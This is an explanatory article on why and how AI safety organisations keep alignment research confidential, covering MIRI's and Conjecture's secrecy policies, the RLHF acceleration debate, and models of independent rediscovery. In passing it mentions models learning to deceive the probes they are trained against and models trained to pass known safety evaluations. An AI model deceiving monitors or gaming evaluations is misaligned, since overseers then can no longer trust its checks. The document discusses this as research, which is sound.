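# Keeping alignment-relevant technology confidential despite parallel development and investor access

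## What is alignment-relevant technology, and what does it mean to keep it confidential?

Alignment-relevant technology is any method, tool or finding that helps make an AI system do what its developers or users intend, and that may also make the system more capable. Some organisations keep part of the technology they develop private, because a method that makes AI safer can also speed up AI development in general or help people who want to misuse it. Keeping it private is hard because other groups working on the same problems may reach the same results, and because the investors and donors who fund the research want to know what they are paying for.

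A hypothetical company of twelve people could face these difficulties all at once. It finds a way to train language models to state fewer falsehoods, and the same method lets a model learn to program from half as many examples. The company has tried the method only on small models, and testing it on large ones would take far more computing power than it can afford. This problem is common, and OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes work that depends on the most advanced ("frontier") models and a lot of computing as often difficult for independent researchers. An investor is interested and asks how the method works. Two larger developers have already published papers that are about one step short of it. If the company publishes, every developer can use the method to improve its models' programming as well as their honesty. If it tells the investor nothing, it will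 probably lose the investment. If it waits, a rival may announce the same method first.

Goodfire, a company that builds tools for examining the inside of AI models, has done work similar to the invented case. Its paper *Features as Rewards* describes a training method that cut false statements by Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, by 58 per cent. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to recognise from the model's internal activity when a factual claim was likely to be false. The model then proposed corrections or retractions, further probes graded them, and the grades became the reward in the next round of training. Part of the 58 per cent comes from running probes while the model is in use and inserting corrections into its answers. Without the inserted corrections, the reduction was 31 per cent. Performance on standard benchmarks did not fall, but Goodfire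 reported no rise either, so this example lacks the capability gain of the invented case. Goodfire also published the method instead of hiding it. The training run cost about $2,500, so a first test is cheap, but a convincing test at full scale may be expensive. When Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) wrote of the most compute-intensive models in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, they had in mind computation worth tens of millions of dollars.

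### What the term covers

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and notes that current work tends to concentrate on behaviour. Alignment-relevant technology also includes the tools for checking whether alignment has worked. It therefore spans both categories that *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) distinguishes: "forward" alignment, which works through training and design, and "backward" alignment, which covers monitoring, adversarial testing and other controls that limit the harm an imperfect system can do.

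Training on human feedback is the best-known example. People compare a model's answers, a separate "reward model" learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the original model towards answers that the reward model rates highly. Delaney and colleagues point out that researchers first developed this as a safety technique, and that it also makes models more helpful to users. It accounted for 31 of the 80 papers on safe development that they found from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Another 19 were about interpretability, which means tools that translate a model's internal workings into concepts a human can follow; Goodfire's probes are a simple example. Nine were about safety evaluations, which test a model for dangerous abilities before its developer decides whether to release it or train it further. These tests can be sensitive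 themselves, because a developer who knows the exact questions can train a model to pass them. The counts cover only published work, and nobody outside the companies knows how much they held back.

Most of this technology is dual-use, meaning it can serve both protective purposes and harmful or risky ones. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the term to AI systems and to the knowledge of how to design them. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the techniques for teaching a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions work equally well for censorship. According to reports they cite, China's internet regulator requires developers to keep a set of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must decline, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Advances in alignment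 do not necessarily make misuse more likely, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats this as an empirical question whose answer can differ from one effort to the next.

The other side is capabilities, meaning what an AI system can do, whether or not it is safe. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) introduced the term "capabilities externalities" for the increases in general ability that safety work brings with it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tried to measure something close to the size of these externalities. It gave 26 chat models a general capabilities score, based on a dozen standard tests, and then checked whether models that ranked high on it also ranked high on safety tests. The correlation was 82 per cent for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 79 per cent for MT-Bench, which measures how well a model's conversation matches human preferences. For a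 test of sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's opinion back, it was minus 67 per cent, meaning the more capable models tended to do worse.

Those models are old now, and it is easy to read too much into the figures. They measure whether more capable models tend to pass a given safety test, not whether a given safety method makes a model more capable. They also depend on how the test is scored. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) looked at a test in which a model reads records of an AI agent's actions and judges whether they were unsafe. Accuracy averaged over the safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records that a model correctly judged safe had a correlation of only 0.16, down from 0.85 when the researchers had tried just nine models.

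Dual-use is a matter of degree, and a label such as "safety research" doesn't show how much a method also improves capabilities. Some safety work seems to improve them very little. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, notes that training aimed at safe behaviour made agents less vulnerable by more than general improvement would predict. A developer can check a particular method by training one model with it and one without, then comparing them on ordinary capability tests, but the result applies only to the current version of the method. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues considered interpretability relatively unproblematic to publish, at a time when people mostly thought of it as a way to inspect finished models. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* sets out a plan to use it during training to choose what a model learns from each example. Goodfire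 expects this approach both to improve alignment and to let models learn from less data, which is a capability gain.

### Four things that can be secret

An organisation with a new result may be trying to keep confidential a trained model's weights, the code that produced it, the method behind the code, or the fact that the method works. Each is harder to keep secret than the one before.

Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The version of Gemma 3 that Goodfire used has 12 billion of them, which fill about 24 gigabytes at two bytes each. A finished model, however valuable, is "a large file on a computer", as Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* puts it. A developer can keep that file on a few guarded machines and watch for large transfers. Customers can still use the model through hosted access, a service that the developer controls and that doesn't give them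 the technology itself. However, an outsider can still train a similar model on the answers that the original gives. Brundage describes this technique, called "distillation", in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* and thinks it is hard to prevent without making the product less useful.

Code is much smaller, and more people need it. Engineers read, copy and change it every day, so it cannot be kept on a few guarded machines. Employees can also take it with them when they leave. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* (Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk) describes recent lawsuits in which AI companies accuse former employees of taking model-related secrets in their last days at work. But copying files often leaves traces, and copyright covers source code. Linklaters' *Protecting proprietary algorithms in 2026* points out that copyright does not cover the underlying logic.

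That logic is the method. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) finds such knowledge spread across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's expertise, and counts 44 ways of attacking it. Some of it can be passed on in a short conversation or a glance at a screen, and an employee who changes jobs takes it along without copying anything. The central trick in Goodfire's work fits into one sentence: run the probes on a frozen copy of the model, so that the model in training cannot learn to fool them. A method can qualify as a trade secret, which is commercially valuable information that the law protects from being taken. Under US law, an owner who doesn't take reasonable steps to keep the information secret may lose that protection, as the Federal Bar Council Quarterly (2025) explains. A court can order damages against someone who takes a method, but competitors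 who have learned it will still know it.

The fact that a method works is the hardest thing to keep confidential, because outsiders can infer it from signs such as a sudden improvement in a product or a small company renting a great deal of computing power. Knowing that fact is useful because much research effort goes into ideas that fail. For example, many researchers expected that a model trained against a probe would learn to deceive the probe and otherwise behave as before. Goodfire agrees that this happens with naive versions, but found fairly simple changes that held up. Researchers who expected the method to fail had little reason to try it. Learning that somebody had succeeded would give them a reason, even without any details.

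The information that leaks most easily is usually the least useful on its own. A thief can run stolen model weights the same day, while a rival who knows only that something is possible must still work out how to do it. That knowledge helps little if a hundred approaches are plausible, but it amounts to most of the secret if there was one obvious approach that everyone had written off.

### Secret from whom, and why

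Confidentiality means that only a chosen few know something. Total secrecy means that nobody beyond the discoverers knows it, or perhaps even knows that there is anything to know. Organisations that say they keep research private nearly always mean confidentiality, if only because total secrecy rules out investors, independent checks and most new staff. They usually rely on non-disclosure agreements, contracts in which people promise not to pass on what they are told. A leak happens when a result spreads, by accident or on purpose, beyond the people who hold it in confidence. Confidentiality can also slow work inside the organisation because, as Brundage observes, dividing up information leaves fewer people looking at each research problem.

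There are many options between full secrecy and full publication. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, divide a release decision into what to release, when, and to whom. The choice of audience deserves the most care, because the possible audiences want different things and pose different dangers.

Publishing a method makes it available to everyone and can't be undone. Rival developers are best able to use it to build more capable systems, but they also build the systems that most need to be safe, so withholding a safety improvement from them leaves those systems less safe than they could be. Casper and colleagues argue that competitors can often share safety research at little risk, at least when it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. That exception covers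 much of the technology discussed here, because companies regard methods that improve both safety and capabilities as sensitive.

Funders want enough detail to judge whether the work is worth their money. Before investing, they carry out due diligence, the checks an investor makes on a company. Afterwards, they may have information rights, which are contract terms that entitle them to see internal information. They also face the disclosure paradox, in which a buyer or funder cannot value an idea without learning it, but need not pay once they have learned it. Investing can also give funders a say over decisions, which is why the founders of Conjecture, a start-up working on alignment, told their investors that they never wanted to give up control.

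Governments regulate companies and buy from them, and foreign governments may be adversaries. A company may want to tell one government about a dangerous result but keep it from another. Outside assessors, who independently test a developer's systems, may need to see a great deal but don't need to build anything with it. Casper and colleagues list secure access for such third parties as a research priority, along with hardware that would let a company prove it is keeping its commitments without exposing proprietary information.

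It is easier to observe what an organisation withholds than why. One motive is to prevent harm. People in the field call true information whose spread could cause harm an infohazard, and here they mostly mean information that speeds up AI capabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, and Conjecture both adopted policies of withholding research for this reason. The other motive is profit. Both motives lead to the same unpublished papers, restricted code and non-disclosure agreements. The legal paperwork also looks similar, because a safety organisation that wants a court's help against a leak will probably have to argue that its infohazard is a trade secret with commercial value. Delaney and colleagues add that research may also go unpublished because writing a paper takes work and the researchers never got round to it.

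This gives outsiders reason for suspicion. When OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, citing malicious uses, one prominent critic suggested that the decision was either futile or a way of creating hype. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established procedures for such decisions partly so that laboratories could not cite misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. An organisation's stated reasons will not show whether its motive is safety or commercial interest, but its conduct may when the two call for different decisions. This happens when a leading AI developer offers a high price for exclusive use of the method, or when part of the work would help everyone's safety and do little for anyone's capabilities, leaving only a commercial reason to withhold it.

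Two pressures work against confidentiality. One is parallel development, in which two or more groups independently reach the same result. It ends a secret without any leak, and the discoverer cannot know in advance its lead time, the period when it alone has the result. The other is funders' demand for access, which means more people learn about the work before it has been shown to succeed. Each pressure makes the other worse. A company that reveals little may take longer to raise money and use up its lead time, and one that hurries because rivals are close will have to tell more people sooner.

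## Why do safety organisations withhold research, and how do they organise it?

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that had worked on AI alignment for over a decade, stopped publishing most of its research. It would now keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called MIRI the first to stop openly publishing all of its findings. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences. Eight years later, the data are patchy and come mostly from people who worked at MIRI.

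### MIRI's reasons

MIRI (2018) gave five reasons for withholding research, only two of them about danger. The institute wanted to reduce the risk of human extinction quickly, and it expected to make progress faster if its researchers did not have to explain and defend their intuitions to a wide audience. It also doubted that anyone would benefit from its half-formed ideas. MIRI thought its work was still at the stage of Michael Faraday's notes on electromagnetism, which ran to hundreds of pages. Other physicists did not need to read those notes, because they could wait for James Clerk Maxwell to condense them into a few equations.

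The fourth reason was that MIRI's insights might help people build more capable AI, and worrying about this stopped researchers from thinking freely. The fifth was that a private default let researchers tell colleagues about an idea straight away and consider whether it was dangerous only when someone wanted to publish it. MIRI had tried this at closed retreats, where researchers said that they thought more freely and that their brainstorming went further. This is weak evidence, because the reports came from people who already found the worry plausible, and nobody measured whether they produced better research.

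MIRI used two comparisons to explain why it could not simply publish the safe ideas and withhold the dangerous ones. The first was interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds. An ordinary program gives the square root of 2 as about 1.414, whereas interval arithmetic gives two numbers that the true answer must lie between. This shows the user how large the error can be but doesn't make any calculation faster. If alignment insights were like this, MIRI wanted to spread them as widely as possible. The second was probability theory, which is not enough by itself to recognise cats in photographs but was central to how people discovered machine learning. An alignment insight of that sort might open up new ways to build powerful AI, perhaps five or ten years later, and its discoverers could not tell in advance whether it would.

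MIRI itself pointed out that this argument is limited. If existing methods were already close to human-level AI, a new theory would have little time to influence capabilities and would mainly affect safety. MIRI's new research looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the technique of repeatedly adjusting a model's numbers to reduce its errors, on which nearly all modern AI depends. AI has since advanced enormously through gradient descent, without MIRI's alternative, so this part of the worry looks weaker than it did in 2018.

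MIRI said it expected secrecy to make it harder to attract and judge new researchers, and harder to raise money, because donors could not see what they were supporting. It also expected less useful criticism from outsiders and less benefit to other people's research. Keeping secrets would take effort and strain friendships. MIRI hoped to offset the recruitment problem and expected to bear most of the other drawbacks "in full". The later it released a result, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely it was that somebody else would waste effort finding it independently. MIRI could accept these drawbacks in 2018 partly because money was less scarce than before.

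### What became of the research

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the private research had "largely failed". Nate Soares, the executive director, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. The announcement gave no technical details, so researchers elsewhere could not learn which ideas to avoid. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee answering questions about its 2025 fundraiser, still thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, but said it had produced essentially nothing.

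Soares didn't consider secrecy among the causes, and nobody can know how the same research would have gone in public. But two people who worked under the policy think it did harm. Abram Demski, whose team MIRI closed in 2024, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that secret research is significantly slower because it lacks the feedback that public research gets. He added that some people at MIRI disagreed. Demski also found it hard to see how secret work was supposed to help. The idea was that something would happen if MIRI discovered something good enough, but he never knew what.

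*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023) describes the year Kwa spent, from September 2022, in a small group that Soares mentored. The group was supposed to absorb Soares's way of thinking about AI, but he withheld most of his detailed ideas because the ideas were close to capability insights. Members could share their own ideas freely but needed his approval to share his outside the group. In practice they could not separate the two, because they would have had to trace which of their thoughts came from which of his, so they mostly said nothing to outsiders. When they eventually talked to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at another organisation, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner.

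Kwa also blamed inexperience, poor communication and a lack of concrete problems to solve, and a colleague thought his account was too negative. Still, secrecy deprived the group of an early warning that it was wasting its time. MIRI had expected to lose useful suggestions from outsiders, but its list understated this other drawback.

Kwa suggested working in public until the results became impressive, then going private. This would avoid most of the drawbacks of secrecy during the long stage when there is nothing worth stealing. But the researchers would have to notice the right moment to switch, and by then their earlier publications might have brought other people close to the same result.

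Confidentiality took longer to cause problems with fundraising. In 2020, when MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million, it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy. MIRI (2024) noted that it had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019, because it received large gifts in 2020 and 2021 and had scaled back its research. A few big funders were evidently willing to pay for work the public could not see. When MIRI turned to smaller donors in 2025, one complained that withholding so much was a poor way to raise money from the public, and asked MIRI to disclose at least how many hours it had spent on the secret projects and roughly what became of them. Sabien replied that fear of speeding up AI explained less of MIRI's reticence than people assumed, and that MIRI also wanted the freedom to try odd projects without justifying each one.

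The policy seems to have gradually fallen out of use, though MIRI doesn't appear to have revoked it. At the end of 2020 it still covered most of MIRI's other research programmes, and Kwa's group worked under restrictions until 2023. By then MIRI was shifting its focus to policy and public communication. In *What is MIRI currently doing?* (2024), staff described its alignment research as "much less than before", so MIRI now has far less research to keep private.

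### Does safety research speed up AI?

MIRI's fears assumed that safety research can make AI more capable. People have argued most about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because it began as safety research and was later used to train ChatGPT. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he argued that researchers had to build a basic solution and watch it fail before they could make progress on harder problems, such as training AI to give correct answers that people cannot easily check.

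Critics replied that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, which brought in money and sped up the development of dangerous systems. Christiano thought the effect was small, because companies could have got nearly the same product through imitation learning, in which a model copies good example answers, and somebody would soon have developed RLHF anyway. He also thought delay was risky, because if AI systems had stayed awkward to use, people would have underestimated them for longer and then invested more abruptly once they noticed what the systems could do. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

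Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano posted this, was astonished. He replied with an estimate that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano answered that ChatGPT had succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to converse directly with users and made it much easier to try, and because people had not noticed how good language models already were.

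Habryka and Christiano resolved some of this disagreement by comparing figures. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which made $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano accepted this and guessed that the increase might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka still thought the harm was greater, since much of the new money would go directly into building the most powerful systems.

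They also still disagreed about how good a chatbot OpenAI could have made without RLHF. Christiano had seen only modest differences between two OpenAI models released before ChatGPT, one trained with RLHF and the other on answers that human reviewers had rated highly. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved so erratically that he considered it commercially unviable. He believed that Microsoft had built it without RLHF, though he was guessing as an outsider.

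All these numbers are guesses, and even those unfavourable to RLHF amount to only weeks. The source of the acceleration matters more to an organisation deciding what to publish. OpenAI published its first results with human feedback in 2017, and the rush of investment followed the launch of ChatGPT more than five years later. A rule against publishing papers would not have prevented that launch, although declining to develop the method inside a company that sells AI might have delayed it.

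One critic observed that if RLHF's developers escape blame for its harm because others would have invented it anyway, they also lose credit for its safety benefit. Christiano answered that the main effect of any research is to get something sooner. That is reasonable, but by the same reasoning their work would have brought the harm sooner too.

H3 ("Hungry Hungry Hippos"), a language model design published in December 2022, is a smaller case in which the influence is easier to trace. Most language models rely on attention, which compares every word in a text with every other word, so doubling a text's length roughly quadruples the computation. H3 largely replaces attention with a method for which the computation little more than doubles. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* found that the H3 researchers had drawn on Anthropic's work on "induction heads", the parts of a model that look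 for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Anthropic had studied these to understand how models work, and the H3 team used the idea when working out how attention solves a simple memory task. The makers of Hyena, a follow-up design, wrote that their work "would not have been possible" without such research.

Most people who replied to the case study in 2023 were unworried. One commenter knew of other capability papers that credited interpretability, but of none that had contributed to the best models. Later work has undermined that judgement. In December 2023, Albert Gu and Tri Dao published Mamba, a design that built on H3 and used an induction-heads task as one of its tests. Nvidia has since put Mamba layers into its Nemotron language models. A broader Stanford assessment, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits the study of attention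 mechanisms with "numerous fundamental improvements". Still, Anthropic's contribution to H3 was a useful way to think about one task, and the architecture might well have appeared without it.

A more general argument against publishing, made in the same discussion, was that capabilities researchers will make more use of any new insight into how models work, because improving capabilities is easier than alignment and far more people work on it. Another commenter objected that this doesn't follow, since one more way to make AI more capable may add little if there are many, while a single workable way to align it could be extremely valuable if there are hardly any. Which of them is right depends on the insight, so a rule that covers a whole field is hard to defend.

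Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, came to a similar view, partly in response to H3. They expected interpretability to become more useful for capabilities as it became more useful for alignment, so it might have been harmless so far only because it didn't work very well yet. They also thought a few findings would have most of the impact, so publishing five minor results without harm is little evidence that a sixth, major one would be safe to publish.

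Hobbhahn and Chan advised researchers to match the audience to the risk. A researcher can send a private document to trusted colleagues, post on a forum where many readers care about alignment, upload a paper to a public archive, or present it at a large conference. Hobbhahn and Chan would start with trusted colleagues if a finding had high potential to advance capabilities. They considered basic discoveries about how neural networks work the riskiest to publish, and thought methods for detecting something inside a model, such as probes, seemed safer. Goodfire has since used probes in training, so that distinction no longer holds.

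Several researchers who were asked for comment thought the question of whether to publish came too late in the process. Stephen Casper and Neel Nanda suggested that if a project would be too harmful to publish, it is often better to work on something else. This avoids the need to keep secrets, but only when researchers can foresee what they will find.

### Conjecture's rules

Conjecture, the alignment start-up that took venture capital, expected its staff to come across dangerous ideas whatever they worked on. In 2022 it published its internal policy for containing them, which applied only to information that could speed up progress towards general AI. This included faster training code and even Conjecture's interest in a technique already described in public papers, because revealing that interest might draw attention to the technique.

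Every project had one of three levels:

| Level | Who may know | How to make it more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals on a written list | To private: every project member and the coordinator must agree |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture or another alignment organisation | To public: every project member and a strong majority of trusted outside researchers must agree |
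| Public | Anyone | Already open, and Conjecture assumed it could not take information back |

A new project at Conjecture began with a conversation between its leader and the "infohazard coordinator", Connor Leahy, the company's chief executive. They discussed what the project covered, what had already been written down, who knew about it and who ought to know. Anyone could ask to start a project as secret. The default answer was yes, and Leahy had to justify a refusal.

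Each secret or private project then needed an access document that listed everyone who knew about the project and any details they could mention more freely. Keeping the list was slightly risky, but without it nobody could check whom they were allowed to talk to. Members moved existing notes into a restricted folder and were then supposed to share information by word of mouth where possible.

To add someone to a secret project, a member first spoke to the project leader and then told the other members, who could object. The coordinator settled disagreements and could veto even a unanimous choice if he privately knew of a reason to. Employees were asked to sign non-disclosure agreements, and anyone who deliberately leaked information, including senior managers, would be dismissed. Leahy judged whether a leak was deliberate, unless he was the suspect, in which case the next person in a fixed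 line of succession did. Honest mistakes were treated more leniently so that people would report them quickly.

Conjecture justified these divisions with a simple calculation. If each of 30 people independently keeps every secret with probability *p*, the probability that all of them do is *p*³⁰. This is 74 per cent when *p* is 99 per cent, 21 per cent when *p* is 95 per cent, and 4 per cent when *p* is 90 per cent.

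The 21 per cent figure assumes that whether one person leaks is unrelated to whether anyone else does. Colleagues share habits, managers and software, so careless behaviour is likely to cluster. If it does, and each person is still 95 per cent reliable, the chance that nobody leaks is higher than 21 per cent, and could reach 95 per cent in the extreme case where either everybody leaks or nobody does. The calculation also leaves out time. Someone with a 99 per cent chance of keeping quiet for a month has only an 89 per cent chance of doing so for a year, if every month carries the same risk.

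Dividing secrets among staff makes leaks smaller but no less likely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company has 30 people and six secrets, and each person has a 5 per cent chance of leaking everything they know. If everyone knows all six secrets, there is a 79 per cent chance of losing them all. If a separate group of five knows each secret, the company loses between one and two on average, but the chance of at least one leak is still 79 per cent because any of the 30 people might talk.

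The coordinator is an exception to this, since he knows everything. A reader from Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, had a different complaint, that a chief executive who alone knows every secret has nobody to discuss the company's overall strategy with. The reader proposed that two people should know everything. This would probably improve decisions, but it would also create a second person who could leak every secret.

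The same reader worried that a busy coordinator could hold up a project for months by not telling people whom they could talk to. The reader suggested deadlines of the same day for a question about sharing a private project, two days for adding someone to a secret one, and five working days for a first opinion on changing a level. Outside researchers would be slower, so the reader suggested that Conjecture ask them to promise a vote within a month.

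Another reader noticed that the unanimity rule made secrecy harder to relax as more people learned the secret. This is partly backwards, because secrets that many people know are the least likely to last. The rule may have been intended to protect a cautious minority, and it does, but it also gives a veto to anyone who is slow to answer.

Conjecture also recognised that secrecy can make employees feel isolated. Most of them were young immigrants who socialised mainly with colleagues, and colleagues mostly talk about work. People who feel isolated are more likely to confide in a friend, so the company considered giving employees at least one project they could discuss openly.

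Conjecture planned to review its confidentiality policy every quarter. One reader asked for a public report after six months, but noted that the policy might make such a report difficult to write. Outsiders cannot easily tell how long the policy stayed in force or whether it prevented any leaks. By early 2023 Conjecture was publicly promoting "cognitive emulation", a plan to build AI that reasons in steps people can follow.

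### How secrets get out

Conjecture designed these rules to prevent accidental leaks and covered espionage in a separate security policy. Its main sanction against people outside the company was that leaking would ruin their reputation in a small field. That may deter researchers who want to stay in the field, but it is less of a deterrent to someone who leaves for a large AI company.

In August 2025, for example, xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, filed a lawsuit in a California federal court accusing a former engineer of taking confidential files about Grok around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI. The allegations concern copied files, which are easier to trace than remembered ideas.

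Keeping ideas confidential depends heavily on the judgement of people who leave. After leaving MIRI, Kwa was less concerned about sharing most of what he had worked on, because a year's effort had not produced anything impressive. He was probably right, but a former member was judging how sensitive the group's ideas were, and an organisation with dozens of former employees relies on each of them to make that judgement.

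Intruders may learn as much about a method from internal messages as from the code. Conjecture prefers talking to writing, which leaves intruders less to find. But new colleagues also have less to read, and every spoken explanation takes up somebody's time.

### Allies and adversaries

Secrecy may slow an organisation's allies more than its adversaries. If one of MIRI's ideas leaked to a single researcher at a large AI company, the company's internal seminars, thousands of engineers and strong commercial interest could quickly spread it to everyone there who could use it. The company would also be good at keeping secret whatever it built on the idea. Alignment researchers are scattered across many small groups. They would hear rumours, wonder whom they were allowed to ask, and perhaps spend months on a problem that MIRI had already solved. MIRI couldn't tell the people who needed to know,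 because it often wouldn't know who they were, especially if they were secretive too.

This objection is strongest when a leak is likely and the adversary is a large institution. Many capable researchers work outside such institutions and would never hear of an unpublished idea, so withholding it does slow them down. Whether withholding is worthwhile also depends on how long it would take someone else to find the idea independently. But small safety groups can take up new ideas and change direction faster than large companies, and they lose much of this advantage when every conversation needs permission.

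Conjecture hoped to reduce this problem by publishing its policy. If other organisations adopted similar rules, their researchers would know what they could tell each other and could talk more freely. The "private" level existed for that purpose, because it let staff share a project with a group such as everyone at Conjecture and at Redwood Research, another alignment organisation. But Conjecture told its staff to use that level sparingly, because it is hard to say exactly who belongs to a group and even harder to keep track of what they have heard.

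## How long can a secret last when others are working on the same problem?

Conjecture's rules could at best stop its own staff from talking, but they couldn't prevent a researcher at another company from having the same idea independently. Sociologists have collected cases of independent discovery for over a century, and security researchers have measured how often different people find the same software flaw.

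### Why several people find the same thing

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. In 1961 another sociologist, Robert Merton, went further and argued, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts, that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made. Henry Cavendish, for example, died leaving many results that nobody knew about, and other people rediscovered them.

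Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, explained that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators focus on the problem. The theory is itself an example, since Merton could name many people who had reached it before him, including Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein.

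Lemley (2011) applied the idea to technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. Inventors build on the same earlier work, and the thirteenth step in a long process is likely to come soon after the twelfth. They also get new tools and materials at about the same time. If batteries become cheap and long-lasting, many people will think of making portable versions of machines that used to need a power socket. Inventors also respond to the same customer demands, and the laws of physics limit the number of solutions. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed their claims to the telephone on the same day. In the invented case of the twelve-person company, two larger developers had already published papers about one step short of its method, so by Lemley's reasoning they were likely to reach it soon.

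Lemley's critics doubt that these inventors found the same thing. IPBiz's *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016) objects that he treats simultaneous inventions as interchangeable when they were not. IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011) disputes his facts about Edison, the Wright brothers and James Watt, among others. Lemley's own account of the light bulb gives the critics some support. He writes that Edison didn't invent it, but found a bamboo fibre that made a better filament than the one in Sawyer and Man's earlier bulb. Edison was therefore one inventor among several, but if he had been keeping a secret, the bamboo might have been the only part worth protecting. Similarly, a rival who announces what seems to be the same method may have found a worse version of it.

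Lists of multiple discoveries also cannot show how quickly rediscovery happens. Merton admitted that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, and that nobody has properly identified these because historians know who solved a problem but rarely how many others tried and failed. He warned that a discovery might stop being inevitable, at least for a while, if funders supported only one or two teams. He also thought that one genius could do the work of many less talented scientists, so counting rival teams may be misleading.

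### A model of lead time

A simple model shows how much rivals and leaks each contribute to the loss of a secret. Suppose that *k* rivals are working on the problem, that each finds the result at a yearly rate *r*, and that insiders leak it at a total yearly rate *m*. In any short stretch of time, the chance of losing the secret is the combined rate, *kr* + *m*, multiplied by the length of that stretch. The chance that the secret survives for *t* years is then

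exp(−(*kr* + *m*)*t*)

and the mean lead time is 1/(*kr* + *m*) years.

In an invented example, four rivals each have a rate of 0.25 per year, and the leak rate is 0.3 per year, which is roughly what Conjecture's arithmetic gives for 30 people who are each 99 per cent likely to keep quiet for a year. Each rival would need four years on average, but the first of the four would succeed after one year on average. The combined rate is 1.3, so the secret has a 27 per cent chance of lasting a year, and the mean lead time is about nine months.

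| Situation | Chance of lasting a year | Mean lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Four rivals, some leaks | 27% | 9 months |
| Four rivals, no leaks | 37% | 12 months |
| Four rivals working twice as fast, some leaks | 10% | 5 months |
| Two rivals, some leaks | 45% | 15 months |
| No rivals, some leaks | 74% | 40 months |

Preventing every leak raises the secret's chance of lasting a year only from 27 to 37 per cent, because in about three cases out of four the secret ends when a rival solves the same problem independently. Preventing leaks matters more when the problem is hard or unfashionable. If each rival would need 20 years on average instead of four, the secret has a 61 per cent chance of lasting a year if leaks are possible and an 82 per cent chance if they are not.

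The model assumes that the rates stay constant, that the rivals work independently, and that a single success or leak ends the whole advantage. It also counts the lead as over when a rival finds the result and says nothing, even though the original discoverer would have no way of knowing.

A hint breaks the first two assumptions. Suppose the company gives an impressive demonstration after six months that doubles every rival's speed. The chance of keeping the secret for the full year falls from 27 to 17 per cent. The rivals' successes are also no longer independent, because the same event sent them all in the same direction. An outside paper or new tool can have the same effect, even if the company makes no mistake.

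The company also has to guess *r*, and its guess may be badly wrong. Suppose it thinks the rivals are equally likely to be slow, with a rate of 0.05 each, or fast, with a rate of 0.45. The average is still 0.25, but the secret's chance of surviving the first year is now 36 per cent instead of 27. If it does survive, its chance of surviving the next year rises to 53 per cent, because a year without a rival announcement is evidence that the problem is hard. The risk is therefore highest in the early months, when the company knows least about how obvious its idea is.

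### Measurements from software flaws

Software vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker misuse a program, are the best source of actual rates of independent discovery. They largely avoid the objection to Lemley, because two people who report the same flaw in the same program have found nearly the same thing. Governments also want to know these rates, because an intelligence agency that keeps a flaw secret to use it leaves the public exposed to anyone else who finds it.

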